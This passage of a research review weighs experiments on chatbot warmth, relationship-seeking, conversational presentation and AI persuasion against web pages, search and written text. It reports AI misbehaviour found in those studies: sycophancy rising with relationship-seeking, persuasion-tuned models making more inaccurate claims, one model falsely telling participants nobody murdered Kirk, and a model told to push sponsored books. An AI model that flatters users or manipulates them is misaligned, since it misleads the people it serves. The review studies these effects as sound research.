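When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high in the warm group (p = 0.030), though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly 1.1 to 3.9). Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases reliance by making people agree with wrong answers. But the effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.057), and it was not significant across all answers (p = 0.077). If the effect is real, warmth probably makes people a little more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

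Whether people checked other sources depended mostly on the person, and the chatbot's warmth had no significant effect. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Participants rated even the "neutral" chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one, so a bigger contrast might have had a bigger effect.

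Genç and colleagues studied whether a chatbot's personality affects people's decisions to donate to a charity, which have more at stake than picking an answer in a quiz. They randomly assigned 360 people to one of eight chatbots, each with a different combination of three traits: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The combination of traits changed how people saw the chatbot and how they felt, but it did not significantly change their decisions. With only about 45 people per chatbot, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

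People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to donate more. Across the whole sample, though, people who trusted the chatbot more were more likely to give. The experiment doesn't support advising charities to make their chatbots more trustworthy, but a charity might have drawn that conclusion from a survey, which would have found only the link between trust and giving. The surveys about media figures could mislead in the same way.

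### A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot

These experiments were too short for a bond to form. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came much closer to assigning a bond at random in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make the model more or less relationship-seeking. They set it at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). Relationship-seeking covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user.

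The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who chatted with their randomly assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic, so some people discussed their emotions and personal lives and others debated government policy. They separately randomised whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

The table compares the groups on scales from 0 to 100. The first column of figures gives the difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding settings, and the second gives the difference between personal and political conversations.

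| What participants reported | Effect of relationship-seeking (points) | Effect of personal topics (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

Relationship-seeking changed how people felt about the chatbot much more than it changed how far they relied on it. The subject of the conversation affected reliance more than feelings, perhaps because a talk about a bad boss can produce advice to follow the next day, while a debate about tax policy usually can't. The small effect of relationship-seeking on reliance is a reason not to assume that a user who feels close to a chatbot will do what it suggests.

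The reliance score also measures action only in part. It averages two self-reported statements, one about wishing to talk to the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week, and the published effect doesn't separate them. Kirk and colleagues included a behavioural test too, which gave people the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. Saying goodbye is a sign of attachment or good manners rather than of acting on advice. Some 44% said goodbye, and the relationship-seeking settings did not raise that share on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

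Even the effect on reliance may come from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, rather than from the bond. In separate tests of the model, raising the relationship-seeking setting from −1.5 to +1.5 increased the average sycophancy score from 36.9% to 88.6%. That range of settings was 1.5 times as wide as the one in the trial. Participants with a warmer chatbot may therefore have received advice closer to what they already wanted to do, which people follow more readily whoever gives it.

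Attachment peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly near the peak. People found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew over the same period, apparently because people came to miss the chatbot more.

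Memory is one of the features that might make a bond with a chatbot less one-sided, but it had little effect. Participants noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, but memory did not change how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it. It moved them only about three points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend. The warm versions seemed more personalised even to people whose chatbot had no memory, so a friendly manner may create much of the impression of being known.

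*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also followed people over time, comparing users of the companion app Replika with a group that used no AI. It tested whether seeing the chatbot as human-like explained its social effects, but did not examine whether users followed advice.

### Surveys of companion use

Many people now have the kind of contact that these trials created. A third of the British adults Kirk and colleagues recruited had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people and heavy users of AI were more likely to have tried it.

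A single survey can show how common companion use is, but not how it affects people. If companion users were lonelier than others, the chatbot might have made them lonely, or loneliness might have led them to the chatbot. Following the same people over time helps a little to separate these explanations. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later and to tell it more about themselves. Heavier social use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being.

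These links were small. The study measured time spent with other people and the later chatbot use at the same point, so either could have affected the other. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not complete the second survey, and those who did may have had unusual experiences with the app.

Neither survey could show that a bond causes compliance, even with perfect response rates. The British survey asked how often people had turned to AI for company or support, and Zhang and colleagues measured engagement and well-being. Neither measured whether people followed a chatbot's advice, and asking about that would not be enough. People who feel close to a chatbot have usually talked to it for longer, so they have had more advice to follow and more chances to mention what they already planned to do. They may also have fewer people around them who would suggest something else. A lonely user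 with a strong bond might act on a chatbot's suggestion because of the bond, because nobody else objected, or because the chatbot agreed with a decision the user had already made. The same ambiguity applies to the deaths that families have linked to companion chatbots.

Asking users about their preferences doesn't resolve it either. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025), in *Personality over Precision*, surveyed 173 Americans and found that daily users of both ChatGPT and Google saw ChatGPT as more human-like than daily users of only Google did. They were also more willing to say they would prefer ChatGPT for its human-likeness even if its information was incorrect or misleading. That could mean that a human manner makes people less wary, or that people who like chatbots rate them higher on every question.

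## The same facts shown as a chat, a page or search results

Researchers can separate these two explanations by giving everyone the same text and randomly assigning how it appears. These experiments come closest to testing the claim that a chat adds nothing to a page with the same facts. They measured how credible participants found the text, how much participants learned from it, or what participants said they would do, but none recorded whether anyone acted on it.

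### Identical text in different settings

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments with 1,222 adults in Britain. Three groups got the same short answers to general questions, such as how many people died when the Titanic sank and what to do on meeting a wolf. One group read the answers as Wikipedia entries, a second watched screen recordings of ChatGPT typing them, and a third watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, speaking them. Half the answers were accurate and half contained two to four errors, including contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised people to make loud noises near a wolf so that it wouldn't notice them.

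People found the answers more credible when they seemed to come from ChatGPT or Alexa rather than Wikipedia. The effects were small to medium and strongest for answers with errors, so people who watched a conversation were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones. This decline was statistically significant only in the second experiment for ChatGPT but in both for Alexa, perhaps because listeners can't reread a sentence that sounded odd.

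In the second experiment, the researchers removed the brand names and logos for half the participants. This made no significant difference, so ChatGPT's reputation doesn't explain the effect. When asked about sources in general, participants said they trusted online encyclopaedias more than chatbots or voice assistants, so asking people which sources they trust would have led to the wrong prediction.

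Anderl and colleagues suspect that a dialogue triggers habits from human conversation, in which people normally assume that a speaker is trying to tell the truth. In the first experiment, participants who watched ChatGPT felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being (3.72 out of 7) than those who read the encyclopaedia (2.49). Participants who felt this more strongly also found the answers more credible, but this is only a correlation.

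Participants watched someone else's exchange and typed no questions themselves, so these experiments tested the effect of a conversational format without interaction. The researchers also excluded 94 people who had looked up the facts online, which anyone can do outside an experiment.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a similar pattern with health claims. Their 405 participants, mostly women and many of them students, read four texts in Polish. Each group saw the texts presented as online articles, conversations with ChatGPT or forum posts. Two texts were true and two were false. One of the false texts claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. The table shows the average ratings, from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

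| How the text appeared | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| Conversation with ChatGPT | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

Format made no significant difference to ratings of the true texts. The false texts scored about 0.4 points higher, nearly half a standard deviation, when they looked like a chat, and higher still when they looked like a forum post. Frequent chatbot users rated the texts in the chat format about the same as other people did. Even in that format, the false texts scored below the midpoint of 3 on average, so the typical reader still doubted them.

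The forum result suggests that the cause isn't specific to machines, though the formats also differed in other ways that could have affected the result. The forum page showed a username that hinted at health expertise, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons.

The difference between true and false texts matters because the availability argument is mostly about accurate, dangerous information. If a chat makes only false claims more believable, it could increase the harm from bad health advice without making correct but dangerous instructions more convincing.

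### More and less conversational answers

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, compares a more conversational chatbot with a less conversational one. The 477 participants believed they were testing a new AI health assistant (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Each submitted one question from a list and got a wrong answer, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

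People found the wrong answers more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The researchers think a chatty manner weakens the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines lack human intuition and judgement. The chattier answers presumably used different words, so the study tested the effect of manner rather than comparing identical text. Each conversation was also limited to one question.

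Liao and Sundar also tested ways of restoring doubt. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which some had to click and others could ignore. The rest had neither. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, but the compulsory button avoids this problem.

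Every answer in that experiment was wrong, so it can't show whether a conversational manner also makes true information more convincing. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues used only accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. They randomly assigned 1,059 German adults to one of four versions. The source was either a chatbot called ChatAI or a scientist called Professor Schmidt. The text appeared either gradually as a chat, with signs that someone was typing, or all at once under headings.

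People rated the unfolding chat as more objective, its source as more trustworthy and its information as more credible. The researchers had expected the chat to seem less objective, because it would remind people of human conversation and its biases. The benefit did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the scientist, so a scientist who answers in a chat window seems to benefit too. Greussing and colleagues suggest that a quick reply may seem honest because it leaves little time to make something up.

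The scientist averaged 5.38 out of 7 for credibility and the chatbot 4.96. A chatbot may therefore lose some credibility for being a machine and gain some for replying like a person. A comparison between a chatbot and a web page with a human author would show only the combined effect.

This experiment found an advantage for true information and the Polish one did not. One possible reason is that the Polish participants saw still images, while the Germans who saw the chat version watched it unfold. Some participants in Britain also watched ChatGPT type. If so, seeing an answer arrive in real time may matter more than its layout. This is only a guess, because the studies also differed in topic and sample, and the static sunscreen text had headings that the chat lacked.

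In an earlier study with 508 people, Greussing and colleagues added a warning that nobody knew what data the chatbot had learned from. Like the icon, the warning didn't require people to do anything. It had no significant effect on trust or credibility, and 55% of participants failed a check on whether they had noticed it.

### Search links and AI summaries

People also have to learn enough to act on information, and chatbots seem to be at a disadvantage here. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared search links with AI summaries in seven experiments with 10,462 people in total.

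In one experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT for as long as they liked, then wrote the friend some advice. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that people who learned from a language model felt they had learned less and put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic.

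The second experiment described in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) controlled for the possibility that ChatGPT had simply given people a narrower range of facts. Each of its 1,979 participants typed a single query, and everyone then received the same prepared facts, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. People who read the summary still ended up with shallower knowledge. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, so the experiment came close to isolating the effect of format.

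In the third experiment, everyone used Google to learn how to lead a healthier life. Some read the standard results and others read AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its links. Those who read the summary learned less deeply, as chatbot users had in the earlier experiments. A search engine can therefore have this effect without any conversation, and chatbots' disadvantage relative to search will shrink as more searches end at a summary.

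Another experiment gave people a version of ChatGPT that showed web links beside its answers, but this didn't close the gap with Google either. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that roughly 800 people took part and only about one in four clicked on a link.

Melumad attributes the difference to "friction". People who use search links have to choose pages, read them and work out how they fit together, which builds a deeper and more personal understanding. A summary does that work for them. According to Hedrih, people who learned from summaries also felt less ownership of the advice they wrote.

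Melumad and Yun then tested how other people would receive the advice. They had 1,501 independent readers rate it without knowing how the writers had done their research, according to a press release reproduced in Price (2025), *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*. The readers rated advice from writers who had used a language model as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice from those who had used web search, and were less willing to adopt it.

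These readers had not done the research with either tool. Science News Explores wrongly attributes their response to the people who had, reporting that users of language models "were less likely to adopt this advice". The experiment measured whether a friend would follow second-hand advice from someone who had asked a chatbot, not whether the person who had asked would act on the answer.

The advice was also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Participants' pay did not depend on its quality, and the friend in the early experiments was imaginary, so someone who wrote three lines may have known as much as someone who wrote ten but cared less about the task. The same pattern appeared in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants personally, which makes boredom a less likely explanation. The experiments measured learning and advice, not whether anyone planted a garden. A separate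 trial with a search group did record which books people chose.

In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned participants to learn about nutrition and meal planning with ChatGPT or Google for at least ten minutes a day over eight days. The Google group typed "-ai" after each query to remove the AI summary. On a knowledge test at the end, the ChatGPT group scored lower on average, particularly on questions that required judgement, such as comparing the nutritional quality of two meal plans.

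Mittal and colleagues didn't hold the facts constant, so different content could explain the result. ChatGPT tended to give people finished solutions instead of general principles. Finished solutions teach nutrition poorly but may still get people to act, because a person can follow a meal plan the same evening without understanding why it is healthy.

### Five arguments as an essay, a chat or a game

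Only one of these studies, *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), combined fixed facts with a live, open-ended chat. The researchers analysed data from 43 people recruited through advertisements at the University of British Columbia and by word of mouth. Each person learned about either recycling or public transport. For each topic, the researchers chose five arguments for greener behaviour and a fact to support each one. One such fact was that recycling aluminium saves up to 95% of the energy needed to make it new.

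Fourteen people read an essay, 14 chatted with a language model, and 15 played a text-based game in which the facts came up during a story. Software tracked the chats and games so that participants could end a session only after all five facts had appeared. All three formats were also meant to persuade participants to take the same side.

Afterwards, participants compared their views with those they held before the session. The table shows the share in each group who reported an increase.

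| What increased | Essay | Chat | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the topic | 29% | 79% | 14% |
| Belief that acting makes a difference | 57% | 69% | 36% |
| Intention to act | 29% | 29% | 21% |

The chat clearly did better than the essay on importance (p = 0.012). But the same share of people, four out of 14, reported a stronger intention to act after each. Conversation may make people care more without making them want to do more, but these results don't establish that.

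The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 14 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in intention runs from roughly 30 percentage points in favour of the essay to 30 points in favour of the chat. The study would have needed about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 29% to 39%. The result for importance is also less secure than its p-value suggests, because the study compared more than a dozen outcomes and one could easily look impressive by chance.

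In another question in the same study, participants rated whether the session had increased their motivation to act. The average was 4.14 out of 5 after the chat and 3.71 after the essay, though that gap could also be chance. Answers to the other motivation question, which sounds almost the same, suggested no advantage for the chat, so the exact wording of such questions may matter a good deal.

The game players scored higher than the essay readers on a quiz 24 hours later, although they said they had learned less. People's impressions of their own learning can therefore be unreliable, which is a reason for caution about the AI users in Melumad and Yun's experiments who reported learning less. However, the thinner advice those users gave also suggests that they learned less.

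A conversation can also put people off. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* describes an experiment in which people rated how likely they were to eat at a restaurant. Some heard its details in a conversation, while others saw them in a table like those on Yelp. When the restaurant's grade was missing, people who had heard the conversation reacted more negatively and were more likely to mention the gap when explaining their decision. They may have found the omission more noticeable and more evasive than they would have in a table.

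### Why trust and learning may pull in opposite directions

These experiments suggest that a chatbot's answer can be easier to believe than the same information on a page, while people who rely on it learn less. The first effect could increase uptake and the second could reduce it. If people act only on information they believe, then:

share who act = share who believe × share of believers who follow through

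Suppose that half the people who find a piece of advice through search believe it, and that 20% of those believers follow it. The share who act is 0.50 × 0.20, or 10%. If a chat raises belief to 60% but lowers follow-through among believers to 16%, the share who act is 9.6%, which is almost the same. A researcher who measured only credibility would expect the chat to clearly increase uptake, while one who measured only learning would expect a clear decrease.

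Which effect is larger probably depends on the act. Growing vegetables takes months and involves problems that the original answer didn't mention, so someone with shallow knowledge may give up. A person who believes the false claim that most patients don't need blood-pressure tablets can stop taking them without knowing anything else, so credibility matters much more for that kind of act.

Knowing little is also less of a problem with a chatbot, because the user can return to it at each step and ask what to do next. Tests of what people remember or can write down afterwards don't measure this. The user may still be less committed than someone who has put effort into a project by spending an evening reading about it, although that evening also gives the reader time to lose interest.

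Deeper learning doesn't always make people more likely to act. Someone who reads several pages may come across risks and objections that a short summary leaves out. The ChatGPT users in Mittal and colleagues' experiment were weakest on questions that required judgement. Shallow learning could therefore make people less likely to follow good advice that takes skill, and more likely to follow bad advice that a better-informed person would reject. For example, someone who has read widely about cancer treatment is more likely to know why ginger can't replace chemotherapy than someone who has read one friendly answer.

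## Persuasive dialogue compared with persuasive text

Most of the format experiments asked people to judge information or learn from it. Other researchers have a system try to persuade people, and compare its conversations with a written message that argues for the same position. If the conversations change more minds, it may be because the system can reply. These trials mainly measure attitudes, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

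### A conversation and a 200-word message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, reported by far the largest comparison. They ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, because some took part more than once). Participants said how far they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues and explained why. They then chatted with one of 19 language models, instructed to argue for a set position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about harmless subjects such as pets and phones. Everyone had to take between two and ten turns. People typically continued past the minimum, though they earned nothing more for it, and the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

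Some participants read a persuasive message of 200 words instead. In the first experiment, a message by the model GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points further. In the third, a message by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.60. The conversations were therefore about half as persuasive again as the messages. (The paper puts the first advantage at 41%, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1.)

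The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again a month later. In the main text, they emphasise that 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained. The supplement also gives figures for the message, and by those figures the conversation no longer had an advantage. The table covers people who answered both surveys, so its initial gap differs slightly from 2.94.

| Treatment | Effect straight afterwards (points) | Effect one month later (points) |
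|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.80 | 3.17 |
| Message by GPT-4o | 6.05 | 3.00 |
| Difference | 2.75 | 0.17 |

The conversation lost almost two thirds of its effect and the message lost half. The conversation's advantage shrank by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.019), though the later estimates are imprecise enough that an advantage of up to about two points could remain. A temporary advantage could still increase uptake of something people can do the same evening, but it matters less if the decision is months away.

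### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly varied how the models tried to persuade, using eight sets of instructions. One set called for storytelling, another for appeals to the person's moral values, and another for "deep canvassing", which means drawing out someone's views before arguing, much as Kalla and Broockman's canvassers did. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the bare instruction.

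In the third experiment, the fact-based conversations were more persuasive than the deep-canvassing ones even though they were shorter, apparently because the model included more content in them. Most deep-canvassing conversations were with OpenAI models, and these averaged between seven and eight messages from the model. The fact-based conversations averaged between six and seven.

The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion (r = 0.77, though the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99), and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across combinations of model, training and instructions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

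The number of claims doesn't fully explain how persuasive a conversation is. In one experiment, the researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would persuade the person most, and sent the top-ranked one. This made two open models, which anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive. It also added about 1.15 claims per conversation, but at 0.30 points each, those claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the gain, so the chosen replies must have been better in other ways too.

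The emphasis on facts also made the models less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims accurate overall, but instructions to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Conversations with the most persuasive combination of settings moved opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate.

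The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims and was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce many supporting facts may run out of true ones.

Personalisation added little. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education and party. This increased the effect by an average of 0.43 points, from a base of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Models without that data could still respond to what the person said in the chat, so the figure measures only the effect of having information about the person in advance.

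### Trials in which text did as well

In *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little benefit from interaction. They used a language model to produce a generic written message, a message customised to the reader, an interactive debate, and a conversation modelled on motivational interviewing. All four changed opinions, but neither customising the message nor letting people reply had much more effect than the generic message. Getting people to reason their own way towards a view gave no clear advantage either.

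Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, randomly assigned 200 people in Israel to four groups of 50. Two groups discussed five policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat, over the messaging app Telegram, one with a person and the other with a GPT-4 bot. The other two groups read a paragraph on each question, written by a person for one group and by the bot for the other. People changed their yes-or-no answer on 19.2% of questions after chatting with the bot and on 18.4% after reading its paragraphs.

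This is weak evidence that the format makes no difference, though Havin and Kleinman treat it as strong. They counted any change of answer, including changes away from the partner's view, and had no untreated group to show how often people change their answers anyway. They also gave the bot random opinions, so it sometimes agreed with the participant from the start. Even if all 250 answers in each group were independent, the results would be consistent with anything from a six-percentage-point advantage for the paragraphs to an advantage of nearly eight points for the chat. People in the live chats were particularly likely to change an answer when their partner disagreed with it, so conversation may have influenced the direction of change more than the total number of changes shows.

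*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) came closer to holding the arguments constant. In the second of two experiments, Walter tried to move Americans towards the middle of a seven-point scale on whether to reduce immigration. Walter drew up a list of ten arguments with supporting figures, five for each side. One group read the list. Another chatted with GPT-4o, which had the same list and was instructed to persuade them. People in a third group each talked to another participant, who could use the list and would earn $1 for persuading them.

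| Treatment | People | Change in distance from the midpoint (scale points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 277 | −0.243 | −0.364 to −0.121 |
| AI chat | 287 | −0.144 | −0.261 to −0.027 |
| Human chat | 283 | −0.095 | −0.223 to 0.032 |

The text had the largest estimated effect, and the change after human chats was not statistically significant, so the abstract oversimplifies when it says that all three treatments reduced polarisation by roughly ten percentage points. None of the differences between treatments was significant. The experiment had no untreated group, so some of the change may be drift back towards the middle after an extreme first answer. But such drift should affect all three groups alike, so it should not bias the comparison between them.

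The trial was large enough to detect an advantage like the one in Britain. That advantage, three points out of 100, would be about 0.18 points on Walter's scale, and the trial's results are compatible with an AI advantage over text of at most about 0.07. The conversion to Walter's scale is rough, because distance from the midpoint is not the same outcome as agreement with a position. Still, the two trials' results seem to conflict, and chance doesn't easily explain the difference.

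People enjoyed the AI chat much more than the text and felt that it addressed their individual concerns better. Neither response predicted a change of opinion once Walter controlled for how much people said they had learned and how much they trusted the source. The treatments also had no detectable effect on how much real money people gave to someone with the opposing view, which averaged 20 to 25 cents out of a dollar in every group.

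### One message that answers the person

Studies of conspiracy theories test the same question with participants who first explain what they believe and why. In one of two experiments in *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) assigned 903 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to one of three treatments. GPT-5.2 argued against their theory over several turns, argued against it in a single message, or chatted about something irrelevant. The single message addressed the reasons each person had given, and the reduction in belief did not require a dialogue.

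The other experiment, with 1,290 people, changed the dialogue itself. Belief still fell when Costello and colleagues told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, when they roughly halved the length of its replies, and when they presented the exchange as a debate. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning. They designed the experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed smaller reductions.

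Aiming to persuade may therefore matter less than one would expect. But the model instructed to inform still gave counterarguments, and the evidence is against most popular conspiracy theories. The answer to an ordinary question may not favor one side.

### A dialogue and a list of facts after two shootings

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, found a clear advantage for dialogue over a fact-checked list of information. They ran one experiment in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held a conspiratorial view of it, and another in the week after the assassination of activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042. In each, they assigned about half the participants to a conversation of at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini, which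 argued against their theory. Others read the list, which had 15 pieces of information about the event, and the rest debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

The dialogue reduced people's belief in their own theory by 5.60 points more than the list did after the first shooting (95% confidence interval 1.48 to 9.72) and by 6.48 points more after the second (3.43 to 9.52). It reduced belief by 6.95 and 7.48 points more than the conversation about pets did. The list therefore reduced belief by only about one point more than the conversation about pets, even though everything in the list was relevant to the event.

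A likely reason is that the list didn't address what the reader believed. Some theories about Kirk's death blamed Israel and others alleged a police cover-up, but everyone assigned to the list read the same 15 items. The two treatments also differed in other ways. The model had instructions to change the person's mind, while the list came only with a reminder that accurate information is important. The dialogue also took about seven minutes.

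After the Trump shooting, hardly anything was known about the gunman's motives, so the model had few facts to offer. It relied less on evidence and logic than in dialogues about older conspiracy theories, and more on open questions, credible sources and arguments for waiting until more was known. Its advantage over the list was nearly as large as after Kirk's death, when more information was available, which is hard to explain by information density alone.

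The first result is less secure than the second. After the Trump shooting, 32 people dropped out of the debunking dialogue, three dropped out of the chat about pets and nobody abandoned the list. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cautiously counted the dropouts as unchanged, but under worst-case assumptions about who left, the advantage over the list could have been due to chance. The second result holds under the same assumptions, but the model wrongly told 34 participants that nobody had murdered Kirk. Researchers can't check a live conversation in advance, as they can a list.

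Follow-up surveys can't show whether the dialogue's advantage over the list lasted, because the researchers combined the list and pet-chat groups. They also warn that the same approach can strengthen belief in conspiracy theories.

### Why the trials disagree

Much of the disagreement seems to come from the texts that the dialogues had to beat.

| Trial | Text | Dialogue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
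| Hackenburg and colleagues | One message of 200 words | About seven to nine messages from the model | Dialogue ahead by about 3 points out of 100 |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues | 15 facts, the same for every reader | At least five rounds about the person's own theory | Dialogue ahead by about 6 points out of 100 |
| Costello and colleagues | One message that answered the person's reasons | Several rounds on the same theory | Effect held up without dialogue |
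| Walter | Ten detailed arguments | A typical chat used four of the ten | No significant difference |
| Havin and Kleinman | One paragraph per question | An open-ended chat with shortened replies | No significant difference |

Dialogue did better than both a short message and a list that ignored the reader's theory. It had no clear advantage over a full set of arguments or a message that answered the person's own reasons. Good text may therefore have most of the persuasive effect of a dialogue. But this pattern comes from only a few trials with different models and participants, and Argyle's generic message doesn't fit it well, since it was neither tailored nor especially detailed.

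Time is another possible explanation. Most adults can read 200 words in about a minute, so the British participants who chatted spent roughly nine times as long on the issue as those who read. Nobody in that study read for nine minutes. Walter's list had more than 500 words, which may be one reason it did so well. But time can't fully explain the difference, because halving the length of the replies did not substantially weaken the dialogues about conspiracy theories, and long deep canvassing conversations persuaded less.

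The evidence conflicts on whether more arguments persuade people more. In Walter's AI chats, each additional argument was associated with about 0.10 points less movement towards the middle. Too many arguments may have caused reactance, or the model may have given more arguments to people who were already resisting. Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence is stronger because they randomised the instructions that produced more or fewer claims, whereas Walter didn't randomise the number of arguments. However, instructions to use facts could also have changed other things about the messages.

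Topic matters less than it might appear. People's firm views on immigration could weaken any treatment, but that wouldn't explain why text did at least as well as dialogue. The two papers on conspiracy theories also had similar subjects and reached different results with different texts. Walter's goal of moving people toward the middle may matter more. Five good arguments on each side already make a case for the middle, so a balanced list suits that goal unusually well, but it would be a poor way to push everyone in one direction.

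### When the content is not the same

The British comparison doesn't test whether a conversation makes the same information more persuasive. In the first experiment, the average conversation with GPT-4o contained nine messages from the model, while readers got one. If the additional messages contained additional claims, the conversation's advantage has at least two parts:

observed advantage = effect of additional claims + effect of everything else, including replies

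If each claim adds 0.30 points, as the comparison of instructions suggests, five extra claims in the conversation would explain 1.5 of the 2.94 points. Ten extra claims would explain all 2.94, which would mean the replies had no effect of their own. Across all three experiments, conversations contained only 5.6 claims on average, which suggests that the number of claims was not the whole explanation. But conversations with GPT-4o may have contained more, and a claim may have a different effect in a long chat than in a short message.

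Walter's experiment has the opposite problem. The model was given the same ten arguments that readers saw, but it typically used four of them, plus one of its own, so the two groups didn't receive the same information. The model's replies might have made each argument more effective without making up for the six it left out.

None of these trials took the claims made in a live conversation and gave them to a different person as text. Such a text would best fit a reader who held the same opinion as the original participant and had given similar reasons for it.

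The additional content matters for predicting how many minds a chatbot will change, but a test of the availability argument has to exclude it.

That distinction is harder to apply when the model also selects the information. In the conspiracy experiments, much of the useful counterevidence was already public, and the model picked out the parts that addressed each person's reasons. A search engine could have returned the same facts, but a believer would have had to look for reasons to doubt their own theory, and few people do that unprompted.

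## Trials that measured what people did

None of these persuasion trials gave people a search engine, and few recorded what people did afterwards. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared chats with a search engine and recorded a choice that participants expected to have real consequences. It also separated the effect of the chat from the effect of trying to persuade people.

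### Choosing a book by search or by chat

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, to receive after the study. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. One group used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page of results. A second group chatted with a language model that showed a sponsored book first but gave every book its original description. A third group had the same kind of chat, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade participants to choose sponsored books.

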